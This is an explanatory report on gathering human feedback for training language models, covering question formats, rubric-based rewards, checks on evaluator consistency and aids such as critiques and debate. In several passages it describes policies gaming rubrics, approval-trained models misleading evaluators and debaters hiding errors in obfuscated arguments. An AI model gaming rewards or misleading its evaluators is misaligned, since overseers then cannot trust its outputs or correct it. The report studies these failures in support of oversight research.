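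The trade-off between cost and quality applies to every method that relies on people, so it is a weak reason to call RLHF itself limited. The case for classifying the single reward function as a fundamental limit has weakened most, because developers can now train reward models that predict a range of scores or vary by user, and these still learn from human preferences. Someone must still decide whose preferences count when they conflict, but a different training method wouldn't settle that either.

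People can still be misled, and training on approval still rewards a policy for misleading them. But the corrected reading experiment suggested that the effect can be much weaker when the policy can earn rewards by being right.

The claim that people can't evaluate difficult tasks well is the closest to the argument about limited information. It holds for a given evaluator with a given amount of time and help. Casper and colleagues wrote that solving this problem would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does", but that depends on how broadly one defines RLHF. If an evaluator uses a testing tool to find a flaw and then prefers the other response, the developer can still train a reward model on that label as before. The tool changes how the label is elicited, and it removes the limit only for flaws that the evaluator can find with its help.

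## Changing the question put to evaluators

An evaluator who has spent an hour on two market reports may know that one has a wrong growth figure, that the other is dull but sound, and that they don't trust either forecast. A choice between the two reports records only which one they prefer. Developers can recover some of the lost information by asking a more detailed question, but it takes longer to answer and gives the evaluator more ways to be wrong. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) say in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that scores and rankings carry a stronger signal than pairwise choices but are harder for people to give.

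| What the evaluator provides | What it adds to a plain choice | Extra effort | Error it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking of several responses | More comparisons per response read | Remembering several responses | Random error |
| A numerical rating | Whether a response is good at all | Keeping the scale steady | Rewarding the better of two bad responses |
| "Equal" | The gap is small | Almost none | Guesses recorded as preferences |
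| "Cannot tell" | The evaluator has no evidence | Almost none | Guesses on pairs beyond the evaluator |
| Strength of preference | The size of the gap | One click | Treating slight preferences as large ones |
| Confidence | How far to trust the label | One click | Giving guesses full weight |
| Response time | A hint about strength | None | As for strength, on quick tasks |
| Marked or corrected passages | Where the fault is | High | Credit for unrelated features |
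| A verdict on each step | Which step failed | High | Credit for faulty reasoning |
| Comments | Reasons | Moderate | Misread criteria |
| Verdicts on a rubric | Separate judgments of named qualities | High to write, moderate to apply | Evaluators looking for different things |

### Rankings and ratings

Rankings save reading time because ranking four long reports provides up to 4.6 bits of information, as calculated earlier, while judging the same reports as two separate pairs provides at most 2. The six comparisons in that ranking are not independent, though, because someone who misreads one report will misplace it against all three of the others.

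A rating can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, notes that a bare preference gives no reasons and no grade that still holds when the set of answers changes. Ratings can also save effort, since eight rated responses imply 28 comparisons. But those comparisons are only useful if the evaluators use the scale in the same way, and one person may give a 7 to a response that another would give a 5.

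In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practicing attorneys to judge answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. In one format, the attorneys chose between two answers. In the other, they scored an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The quality ranking implied by their choices correlated with the intended ranking at 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

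Individual judgments were much less reliable than the combined order. On a win-rate measure for individual judgments, choices reached 0.669 and rubric scores reached 0.542. The study collected 1,530 choices, or 51 per task, so averaging removed most of the random error from the combined order.

The design also favored choices over rubrics. According to *SoK*, nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, and the three quality levels came from different prompts, which made every aspect of an answer better or worse together. A general impression is enough to rank such answers, but it may not be enough when one answer covers the tax issue well and the other covers the contract issue well. Written criteria should help most in those cases.

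### Ties, skipped questions and confidence

If evaluators must choose, some of their labels will be guesses between responses they consider equal. The Davidson model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, adds a third answer. If $g = r_A - r_B$ is the reward gap, then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu},$$

and $P(B)$ has $e^{-g/2}$ on top. The number $\nu$ measures how readily evaluators call a tie, and at zero the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model again. If $n$ evaluators judge a pair, with $n_A$ choosing A, $n_B$ choosing B and $n_T$ calling a tie, the log-likelihood is

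$$\ell = \frac{g}{2}(n_A - n_B) + n_T \ln \nu - n \ln\!\left(e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu\right).$$

The developer fits the rewards and one value of $\nu$ to the whole dataset. With $\nu = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, evaluators choose A 50.6% of the time, choose B 18.6%, and call a tie 30.7%. If they had to choose and split those ties evenly, A would get 66% of the labels, and an ordinary reward model would estimate the gap at 0.66. Dropping the ties would give the right gap for this pair, since A gets 73% of the remaining labels, the share an ordinary reward model predicts for a gap of 1. But it would discard useful evidence, because a pair that most people call equal probably has a small reward gap.

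Developers should record "cannot tell" separately from a tie. When an evaluator has checked two spreadsheets and calls them equal, that is evidence that the gap in quality is small. If an evaluator who doesn't understand the formulas is recorded as choosing a tie, the reward model will be trained to score the spreadsheets as equally good without any evidence that they are. Developers should leave "cannot tell" answers out of the loss but keep a record of them. The skipped pairs are often the hardest, so without further work on them the reward model will have the least training data on the cases that most need expert judgment. Developers should also track how often each evaluator skips, because people paid by the item have a reason to skip anything long.

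Asking evaluators how confident they are can make the same labels more informative. Suppose evaluators are right 76% of the time, so that each label carries about 0.20 bits. Now suppose they mark half of their labels "sure" and are right on 95% of those and 57% of the rest. Overall accuracy is still 76%, but the average label now carries 0.36 bits. The developer needs gold labels to measure these two accuracies, since people who say they are 95% sure may be right much less often. Asking for confidence also doesn't help when a persuasive mistake leaves everyone sure of the wrong answer.

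Confidence differs from strength of preference. A reviewer can be certain that one program is slightly better, or suspect without much evidence that it is far better.

### Strength of preference and response time

Knowing how strongly people prefer one response to another helps a reward model generalize. If someone strongly prefers A to C and slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C, though nobody asked them to compare those two. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, then trains the model so that the gaps between the two responses' scores follow the same order. It uses only the order and can sort each evaluator's comparisons separately, so it doesn't matter if one person says "much better" more readily than another.

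The researchers tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair of language model responses. They evaluated the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

- Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which could easily be chance.
- Response time, compared within each evaluator's own answers, was not a useful signal.
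- Agreement among the four evaluators raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

When it used agreement as the signal, the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. This may not save work, because measuring agreement takes several labels per pair. But a developer who already collects several labels per pair could get this benefit by keeping the individual votes.

The disappointing result for response time conflicts with a well-developed theory. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this to learn preferences from fewer choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain the link with a drift-diffusion model. Evidence accumulates in a person's mind at a rate $\mu$, along with random noise, until it reaches a threshold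 for one option or the other. With the threshold set to 1,

$$P(A) = \sigma(2\mu), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh \mu}{\mu},$$

where $T$ is the time spent deciding. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of $2\mu$.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

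Choices barely distinguish a gap of 4 from a gap of 8. Among 50 labels, a gap of 4 would produce about one choice of B, and a gap of 8 almost certainly none. But people decide about twice as fast when the gap is 8, so response time adds the most information where choices are nearly unanimous. Sawarni and colleagues confirmed the advantage in experiments with simulated data and with preferences between images.

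Long documents make response time a poor signal of preference strength, because the recorded time includes reading, which varies with the text. If reading two contracts takes between 50 and 70 minutes and deciding takes one or two, nearly all the variation comes from reading. The MultiPref crowdworkers also had to state the strength of their preference and justify it, which Kaufmann and colleagues suspect hid any link between preference strength and response time. On complex work, a fast answer may mean that the evaluator skipped the checks. Response times are still worth recording, because they show which evaluators answered too quickly to have read the material.

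### Correcting, marking and commenting

A comparison doesn't show which part of the preferred response was better. The two responses may differ in accuracy, length, tone and wording, so the reward model needs many labels to learn which differences mattered. If an evaluator instead corrects a response, the original and corrected versions differ only where the evaluator found something wrong.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *RLHF-V* on image-describing models that are now obsolete. Annotators rewrote the passages in which a model had described something that wasn't in the picture. They corrected 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages each. The researchers then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives each word in a corrected passage five times the weight of other words. If 10 words out of 60 were corrected, those 10 would carry half the total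 weight instead of a sixth.

| Model | Responses with any invented detail | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary questions about images | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Full method, with corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone produced half of the overall improvement, but only the full method made invented objects less common. Both results come from a test of 146 examples. The extra weight on corrected passages made little difference, since standard DPO on the same corrections left invented details in 57.5% of responses.

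Yu and colleagues also trained their model on 2,200 rankings from another project, and found that these reduced invented details about as much as 200 corrections did. But the rankings concerned different responses collected by different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Correcting a response also takes longer than choosing between two.

Correcting a fault requires more knowledge than finding one. A reviewer may see that no source supports a market figure but not know the correct figure. They can still mark the passage, which gives the model an example of what to avoid but not of what to write instead. Neither marking nor correcting passages suits a report whose sentences are all accurate but which answers the wrong question.

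Evaluators can also judge each step of an argument or calculation. If one step in a ten-step calculation is wrong, identifying that step provides 3.3 bits more information than marking the whole calculation wrong, assuming each step is equally likely to contain the error. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain that step-level feedback is meant to catch correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which a judgment of the final answer would reward. They trace the approach to work on mathematics in 2023 and list methods from 2025 and 2026 that apply written criteria to each step. The approach works best when a task has clear steps, and it can miss omissions, such as a business plan's failure to consider the firm's main competitor.

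Free-text comments can contain all of this, but no formula turns a comment into a reward. Hejna and Sadigh make the same observation about spoken or written instructions to robots. Comments also don't always accurately record why someone chose a response, as the choice-blindness experiment showed. Developers can still look for complaints that recur across comments and turn them into questions for every evaluator. If evaluators keep objecting to unsupported figures, the next version of the task can include a question about whether each figure has a source.

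### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics come from education, where they help different teachers grade essays by the same standard. For language models, a rubric usually consists of yes-or-no criteria with weights. Experts can write the criteria, a language model can draft them, or experts can edit a model's draft. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI turned such lists into a training signal in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The reward for a response is

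$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Common mistakes, or pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9, which a response earned by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and the model replies, "Check with your pharmacist first. Paracetamol may be a better choice."

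| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist | Important | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Suggests an alternative | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids saying that a normal dose is safe | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |

The reward is 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A reply that said only "Ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises your risk of serious bleeding" would also earn 1.9 points, from the first and last criteria. The weighted sum therefore rates the two replies equally, although only the second states the danger.

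*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how policies exploit this by meeting easy criteria to offset a critical one they miss. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response earns their points only if it meets all of them. If the bleeding warning and the pitfall form a group worth 1.9, the first reply's reward falls to 1.0 out of 2.9, or 0.34, and the second reply's stays at 0.66. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving an AI judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version performed best, though a developer can't see how the judge weighed each criterion.

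They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. An AI judge supplied the reward in every row below.

| Basis for the judge's score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| General rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model | 32.0% |
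| Rubric written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each improved the score by about 8 points, and together by 12. The judge seems to have needed information about what a good answer contains, and either source supplied much of it. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

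Some of the gain may come from how the responses were scored. HealthBench uses rubrics, and GPT-4o mini judged responses in both training and evaluation, so the policy may have learned to score well with that judge. In a separate experiment, rubric training also produced a smaller gain, of up to 7% over training on general ratings, on a multiple-choice science test that isn't scored with a rubric.

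The last two rows suggest that a model can write criteria about as well as people can if it sees a good answer first. Without one, it may do much worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges were 27% more accurate on difficult comparisons when they used criteria written by people instead of models. The model-written criteria tended to focus on format and length and overlook unstated requirements. In another study they cite, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judging from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

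### Agreement on an incomplete list

Suppose a third reply about ibuprofen meets all four criteria but also tells the user they could instead skip their blood thinner for a day, which could cause a stroke. None of the criteria covers that advice, so the reply earns a perfect score, and ten evaluators would probably agree on every item. If they had simply chosen the better of two replies, some would have noticed the advice and rejected the reply, so the evaluators would have agreed less but judged more accurately.

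The near-perfect agreement on the MKA benchmark, described earlier, has the same limitation. A list can also include qualities that don't matter. Chen and colleagues cite a study that compared the qualities in a rubric with the rate at which customers went on to buy. Some qualities predicted sales well and others hardly at all, and the total score predicted sales less well when it included the weak ones.

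*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem during training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics for medical and science questions, with a fairly accurate AI judge checking the criteria. Strong AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while those judging without it preferred the original model's. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

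Most of the gains came on criteria that require a response to contain something. The easiest way to meet many such criteria is to say more, and each extra claim could be wrong. The criteria in this dataset all had positive weights, so a false statement didn't lower a response's score unless it made the response fail one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational. They didn't ask people to compare the responses, and AI judges have their own biases, although those usually favor longer answers.

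A rubric written for the original model's mistakes can't cover every new mistake that appears as the policy changes. Once most responses meet every criterion, the reward also stops separating good work from excellent work. Several recent methods therefore write new criteria during training by comparing the current policy's responses with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues also describe a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list doesn't predict at all. This is a worst case across all possible tasks, so it is a good argument against using one list for everything, but only a weak argument against using a careful list for a single task.

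Developers can guard against gaps in the rubric with little extra effort by asking evaluators for an overall choice as well as the rubric verdicts. When evaluators prefer the response with the lower rubric score, the developer can ask them what the rubric left out. *SoK* suggests another combination, in which evaluators compare two responses on each criterion and give a reason, but says nobody has tested it.

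### What evaluators should assume about the model

Different instructions can lead an evaluator to label the same material differently. Instructions rarely specify how capable the evaluator should assume the model to be.

Suppose an agent can update a database directly or make a backup first. Updating directly scores 1 point more than making a backup if the agent makes no mistake and 20 points less if it does, so it is better on average only if the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. An evaluator who watches a flawless demonstration and assumes the agent will always perform that well should prefer the direct update. But if the trained agent makes a mistake 10% of the time, updating directly scores 1.1 points less on average than making a backup.

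In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. Participants compared pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video.

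People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants in quality checks and analyzed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect might differ in size among ordinary evaluators.

The researchers also varied the evaluator's beliefs in a simulation. An agent crossed a grid with a cliff, and some of its moves were random. The simulated evaluator assumed that a certain share of moves were random, and this assumption could be wrong.

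| Evaluator's assumption | Return when no moves are random | When 10% are random | When 30% are random | When 50% are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. When half the agent's moves were random, an evaluator who assumed perfect control favored paths close to the cliff, and the agent often fell off. But overestimating the randomness did more harm to a capable agent. The perfect agent's return dropped from 7.92 to 1.71 when the evaluator assumed that 30% of its moves were random.

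Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a model's known limits and showing them examples of its current behavior as training proceeds. But their theory implies that evaluators should judge what the model will be able to do after training. Examples of current failures could make them too cautious, so the instructions should also say which failures the developer expects training to fix. For a finished document that the model won't have to produce again, the model's future ability matters much less, and evaluators can just judge the document.

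Developers could go further and train evaluators to choose by the rule they assumed when designing the reward model. For many reward models, developers assume that evaluators add up the value of everything shown in a clip. For others, they assume that evaluators compare each decision with the best one available. Suppose one car saves ten seconds but ends the clip in a dead end, while another is slower but ends on the right road. An evaluator using the first rule would prefer the faster car, and one using the second would prefer the slower car. Developers could teach either rule, and the labels would then fit the corresponding model better.

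But the better fit might only show that people had learned the rule. If an evaluator would have chosen the slow car before the lesson and chooses the fast one afterwards, the developer has changed the preference they set out to measure. This matters a great deal when the aim is to find out what people value, but little when the developer has a legitimate standard to teach, such as what counts as a security flaw. A developer could test for this by training one policy on labels from people who were taught the rule and another on labels from people who weren't, then asking a new group who haven't been taught the rule which policy behaves better. If they prefer the first policy, the lesson helped people express what they wanted.

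### Checking answers with repeated questions

A developer can find out how much the question affects the answers by asking some questions again. Suppose 50 evaluators each judge 200 pairs of responses, and 20 of those pairs are unmarked repeats. Eight appear unchanged after several days, and six appear with the two responses in the opposite order. For the last six, the wording of the question changes. If it changes from "Which response is better?" to "Which response is worse?", a consistent evaluator should pick the other response.

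Exact repeats show how much people vary when nothing has changed. If evaluators repeat their choice 80% of the time, the same formula that converts agreement into accuracy implies that each gives their own usual answer about 89% of the time. This assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent and equally common on every pair. If evaluators repeat their choice only 70% of the time when the order is reversed, order accounts for the other 10 points. With 400 exact repeats and 300 reversed pairs, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Without the exact repeats, the developer might have attributed all the changed answers on reversed pairs, 30% of the total, to order.

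Researchers can also check for order effects without repeating any comparisons. If the software randomizes the order of the two responses, evaluators should choose the one shown first half the time. In 10,000 labels, even a rate of 52% would be strong evidence that position affects their choices.

Eight repeats are far too few to judge one evaluator, because someone who gives the same answer to 80% of repeated questions in the long run will often score anywhere from 60% to 100% on eight. Developers should therefore use early results to improve the question, and wait until an evaluator has answered perhaps 80 repeats before giving their labels less weight. Even then, removing inconsistent evaluators can change which views the dataset represents, as it did with the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Some questions should also have gold labels, because an evaluator can be consistent but inaccurate.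 For example, someone who always prefers the longer response will pass all of these checks.

In this design, the checks take up 10% of the work. That takes little time when the answers are short, but for 30,000 one-hour comparisons it would take 3,000 hours of expert time. For comparisons that long, a developer could repeat a few hundred pairs spread across all the evaluators, which is enough to measure the reliability of the question but not of each evaluator.

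## Helping people judge work they cannot check alone

Evaluators can't report a flaw they never found, even when asked a better question. Developers can help them find more flaws, while leaving the final judgment to them, by splitting the work into smaller pieces, showing them a model's criticisms of the work, staging a debate between two models, or giving them search tools and more time.

### Splitting responses into claims

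An evaluator comparing two long responses has to remember both, match the passages that cover the same point, and notice where they differ. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does much of the matching. GPT-4 splits each response into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence saying that an actor has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing and another about directing. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question, and the interface prints less relevant claims in lighter gray. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, with a keyword for what they have in common. The evaluator can still read both responses in full.

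In the main experiment, 160 crowdworkers each judged five pairs of responses with this interface and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the correct response 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. When the researchers left out people who gave the highest certainty rating, the gain was 6.4 points. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

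By the earlier formula, raising accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3% roughly doubles the information in a label, from about 0.04 bits to 0.08. The interface adds 18 seconds to each comparison, so it yields more information per hour as long as an ordinary comparison takes longer than that. But no group spent an extra 18 seconds rereading the original responses, so the study can't separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the extra time.

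The responses counted as correct came from HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. If 24% of the labels are wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the participants' errors, DxHF raised true accuracy from about 72% to 81%, and the label noise hid part of the improvement. But the experiment used only ten pairs. If two or three of their labels were wrong, all 160 participants were scored against the same errors, and DxHF could have scored well by leading people to repeat the original crowdworkers' mistakes.

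Shi and colleagues also removed questions that required specialist knowledge, so the result provides little evidence about complex tasks. In a follow-up, 36 people used the full interface and two reduced versions. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the shading. The reduced versions led to one and four fewer correct judgments out of 108, differences too small to show which feature helps.

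DxHF's designers acknowledge that it suits comparing facts better than judging tone, style or coherence. Suppose a legal memo says on page 2 that a client had 30 days to give notice, on page 9 that the client gave notice after 40 days, and on page 20 that the client has a strong case. Each claim may seem fine until someone reads them together. A list of claims also can't show what both responses left out. If GPT-4 drops a qualification, or the relevance score fades an important claim, every evaluator sees the same misleading list.

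### Judging a book through its parts

OpenAI used an earlier form of decomposition in 2021 to train a model to summarize whole books. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Evaluators judged each summary against the text it was based on, so they could give feedback without reading the book.

For example, a model could summarize a 100,000-word book by first writing a 100-word summary of each 1,000-word passage. It would then put these 100 summaries into groups of ten, summarize each group in 100 words, and summarize the ten results to produce the final summary. This produces 111 summaries, and an evaluator can check any one of them by reading 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes.

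OpenAI reported that about 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, but that many read more like lists of events than coherent summaries. The model was a version of GPT-3 that is now obsolete, and current models can read a whole book at once. Evaluators still don't have time to read whole books, so the approach remains relevant to human feedback.

Its main weakness is that a detail dropped early can't be recovered later. A murder mystery may mention a broken watch in chapter 2 that identifies the killer in the last chapter. An evaluator who sees only chapter 2 could reasonably prefer a summary that omits the watch, so the final summary might fail to explain the ending even if every local label is sensible. Losses also accumulate when a detail is clearly important. If each of three levels keeps it 90% of the time, it reaches the final summary only 73% of the time.

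Software can also fail when its parts each work but make incompatible assumptions. Developers can reduce this risk by having some evaluators judge the whole product, but those evaluators then face the original problem of judging work they cannot check alone, though for fewer items.

### Critiques written by a model

Checking a reported error is usually easier than finding one, so a developer can have a model read the response and list suspected errors. The evaluator decides which are real and how much they matter, then labels the response. This method is meant to catch errors that evaluators overlook because they lack time or don't know where to look.

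In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques written by a model help people find flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. However, the critiques seemed to omit some flaws that the models could detect.

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe the result as mixed because CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but the team did not outperform CriticGPT.

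Both models are out of date, but false alarms could become a greater problem as the work under review improves. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. If half of the programs are flawed, 80% of its reports are correct, but if only 10% are flawed, just 31% of the same critic's reports are correct. Evaluators would then spend most of their time ruling out false alarms, and any they accepted would count against a sound program.

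Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee better labels. A critic might list six minor faults in one report and miss the false figure that makes the other report useless. The evaluator could confirm that all six faults are real and still choose the worse report. The evidence from 2022 and 2024 is mainly about how many flaws people and models found, so it can't show how often this happens.

Another danger is that one critique influences everyone who reads it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small test in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference submission. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given the submission 3, 6, 6 and 8. One of the four, who also consulted the manuscript, warned that the critique could be biased.

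Four ratings can't show whether the critique caused the change or which scores were more accurate. A developer who saw agreement rise this way might conclude that the critique had reduced random error, when it could have replaced that error with one the evaluators shared. Giving each evaluator a separately written critique would help only if the critiques didn't all miss the same problem.

### Debate between two models

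In a debate, two models argue for different answers and criticize each other's arguments, and an evaluator decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each model has a reason to point out weaknesses in its opponent's case that an adviser working alone would have no reason to mention.

In theory, debate lets an evaluator settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. The evaluator first asks each model for its result after step 512. If they disagree there, the dispute began in the first half, and if they agree, it began in the second. After ten rounds of halving, only one disputed step remains. The honest model wins because the evaluator can check that step by hand.

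Few real arguments divide this neatly. A debater may present what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. A debater can also win by exploiting a mistake that evaluators make consistently. Debate doesn't remove these shared mistakes, and models trained to win debates could learn to find them.

Earlier experiments on debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not make evaluators more accurate on reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a passage that the evaluator couldn't see. A 2024 study with AI judges found that, without such hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

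Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the participant could ask it questions.

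| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In that row, the group gave 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group happened to start below 50% on questions with two options, so even random changes to its answers would have raised its accuracy. Its final score isn't clearly above chance for a group of that size.

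The first three rows together give a better estimate, because all three groups answered the same question before and after a debate. By the same reconstruction, accuracy across these 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%, so debate probably helped, but by closer to 10 points than 16.

Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Voting did better. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants' existing answers, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident participants more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. People who reported high confidence after a debate were also right more often. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

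The debate results look better partly because consultancy is easy to beat. Someone who always believes a consultant that is wrong half the time will score 50%. Real models are often right much more than half the time, so accepting the model's own answer is a harder baseline to beat. Before any debate, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as AI judges answered 85–93% of these questions correctly. Someone who asked one of them would have done much better than the people who read debates. Debate is meant for cases where a developer can't trust such an answer, but this experiment doesn't show that people could supervise the models reliably in those cases.

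Debate helped the five models less consistently than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how weaker models can use debate to assign rewards without relying on people's verdicts.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used the more demanding comparison. They gave each of 192 people four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, now obsolete, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants answered alone, questioned the model, and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before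 questioning it.

Participants were right 73% of the time when they had read both arguments and 69% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without the arguments was significantly less accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time. On average, talking to the model made people more accurate than they had been alone, but they would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time.

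The arguments did make people defer less to the model. Someone who started out undecided would typically have become 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments, but only 74% sure with them. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. The model got only a quarter of the questions wrong, so this benefit had little effect on the overall score.

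An aid like this could be worth using even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. If a model is usually right, an evaluator who approves everything will score well but never catch an error. Developers most need accurate labels on the errors, so they should measure evaluators' accuracy separately on correct and incorrect outputs.

The study also helps explain a more optimistic result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer on everything else. This is a good strategy while people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to find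 flaws in the model's reasoning, and it will help less as models learn more.

### Search tools, references and extra time

The simplest aids give evaluators more information or time, without advice. An evaluator may need only a search engine, a reference answer, a program to run the code, or another half hour. These aids target errors caused by missing evidence and tight deadlines, and any more elaborate aid should have to outperform them.

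In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-option questions on similar topics. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. A separate group of ten people had the web but no AI answer or guidance.

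| Help provided | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and web search | 53 (approximately half) | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, research questions and web search | 53 (approximately half) | 73% |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% |

The research questions did not help, and experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a non-expert. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were about as accurate as someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking.

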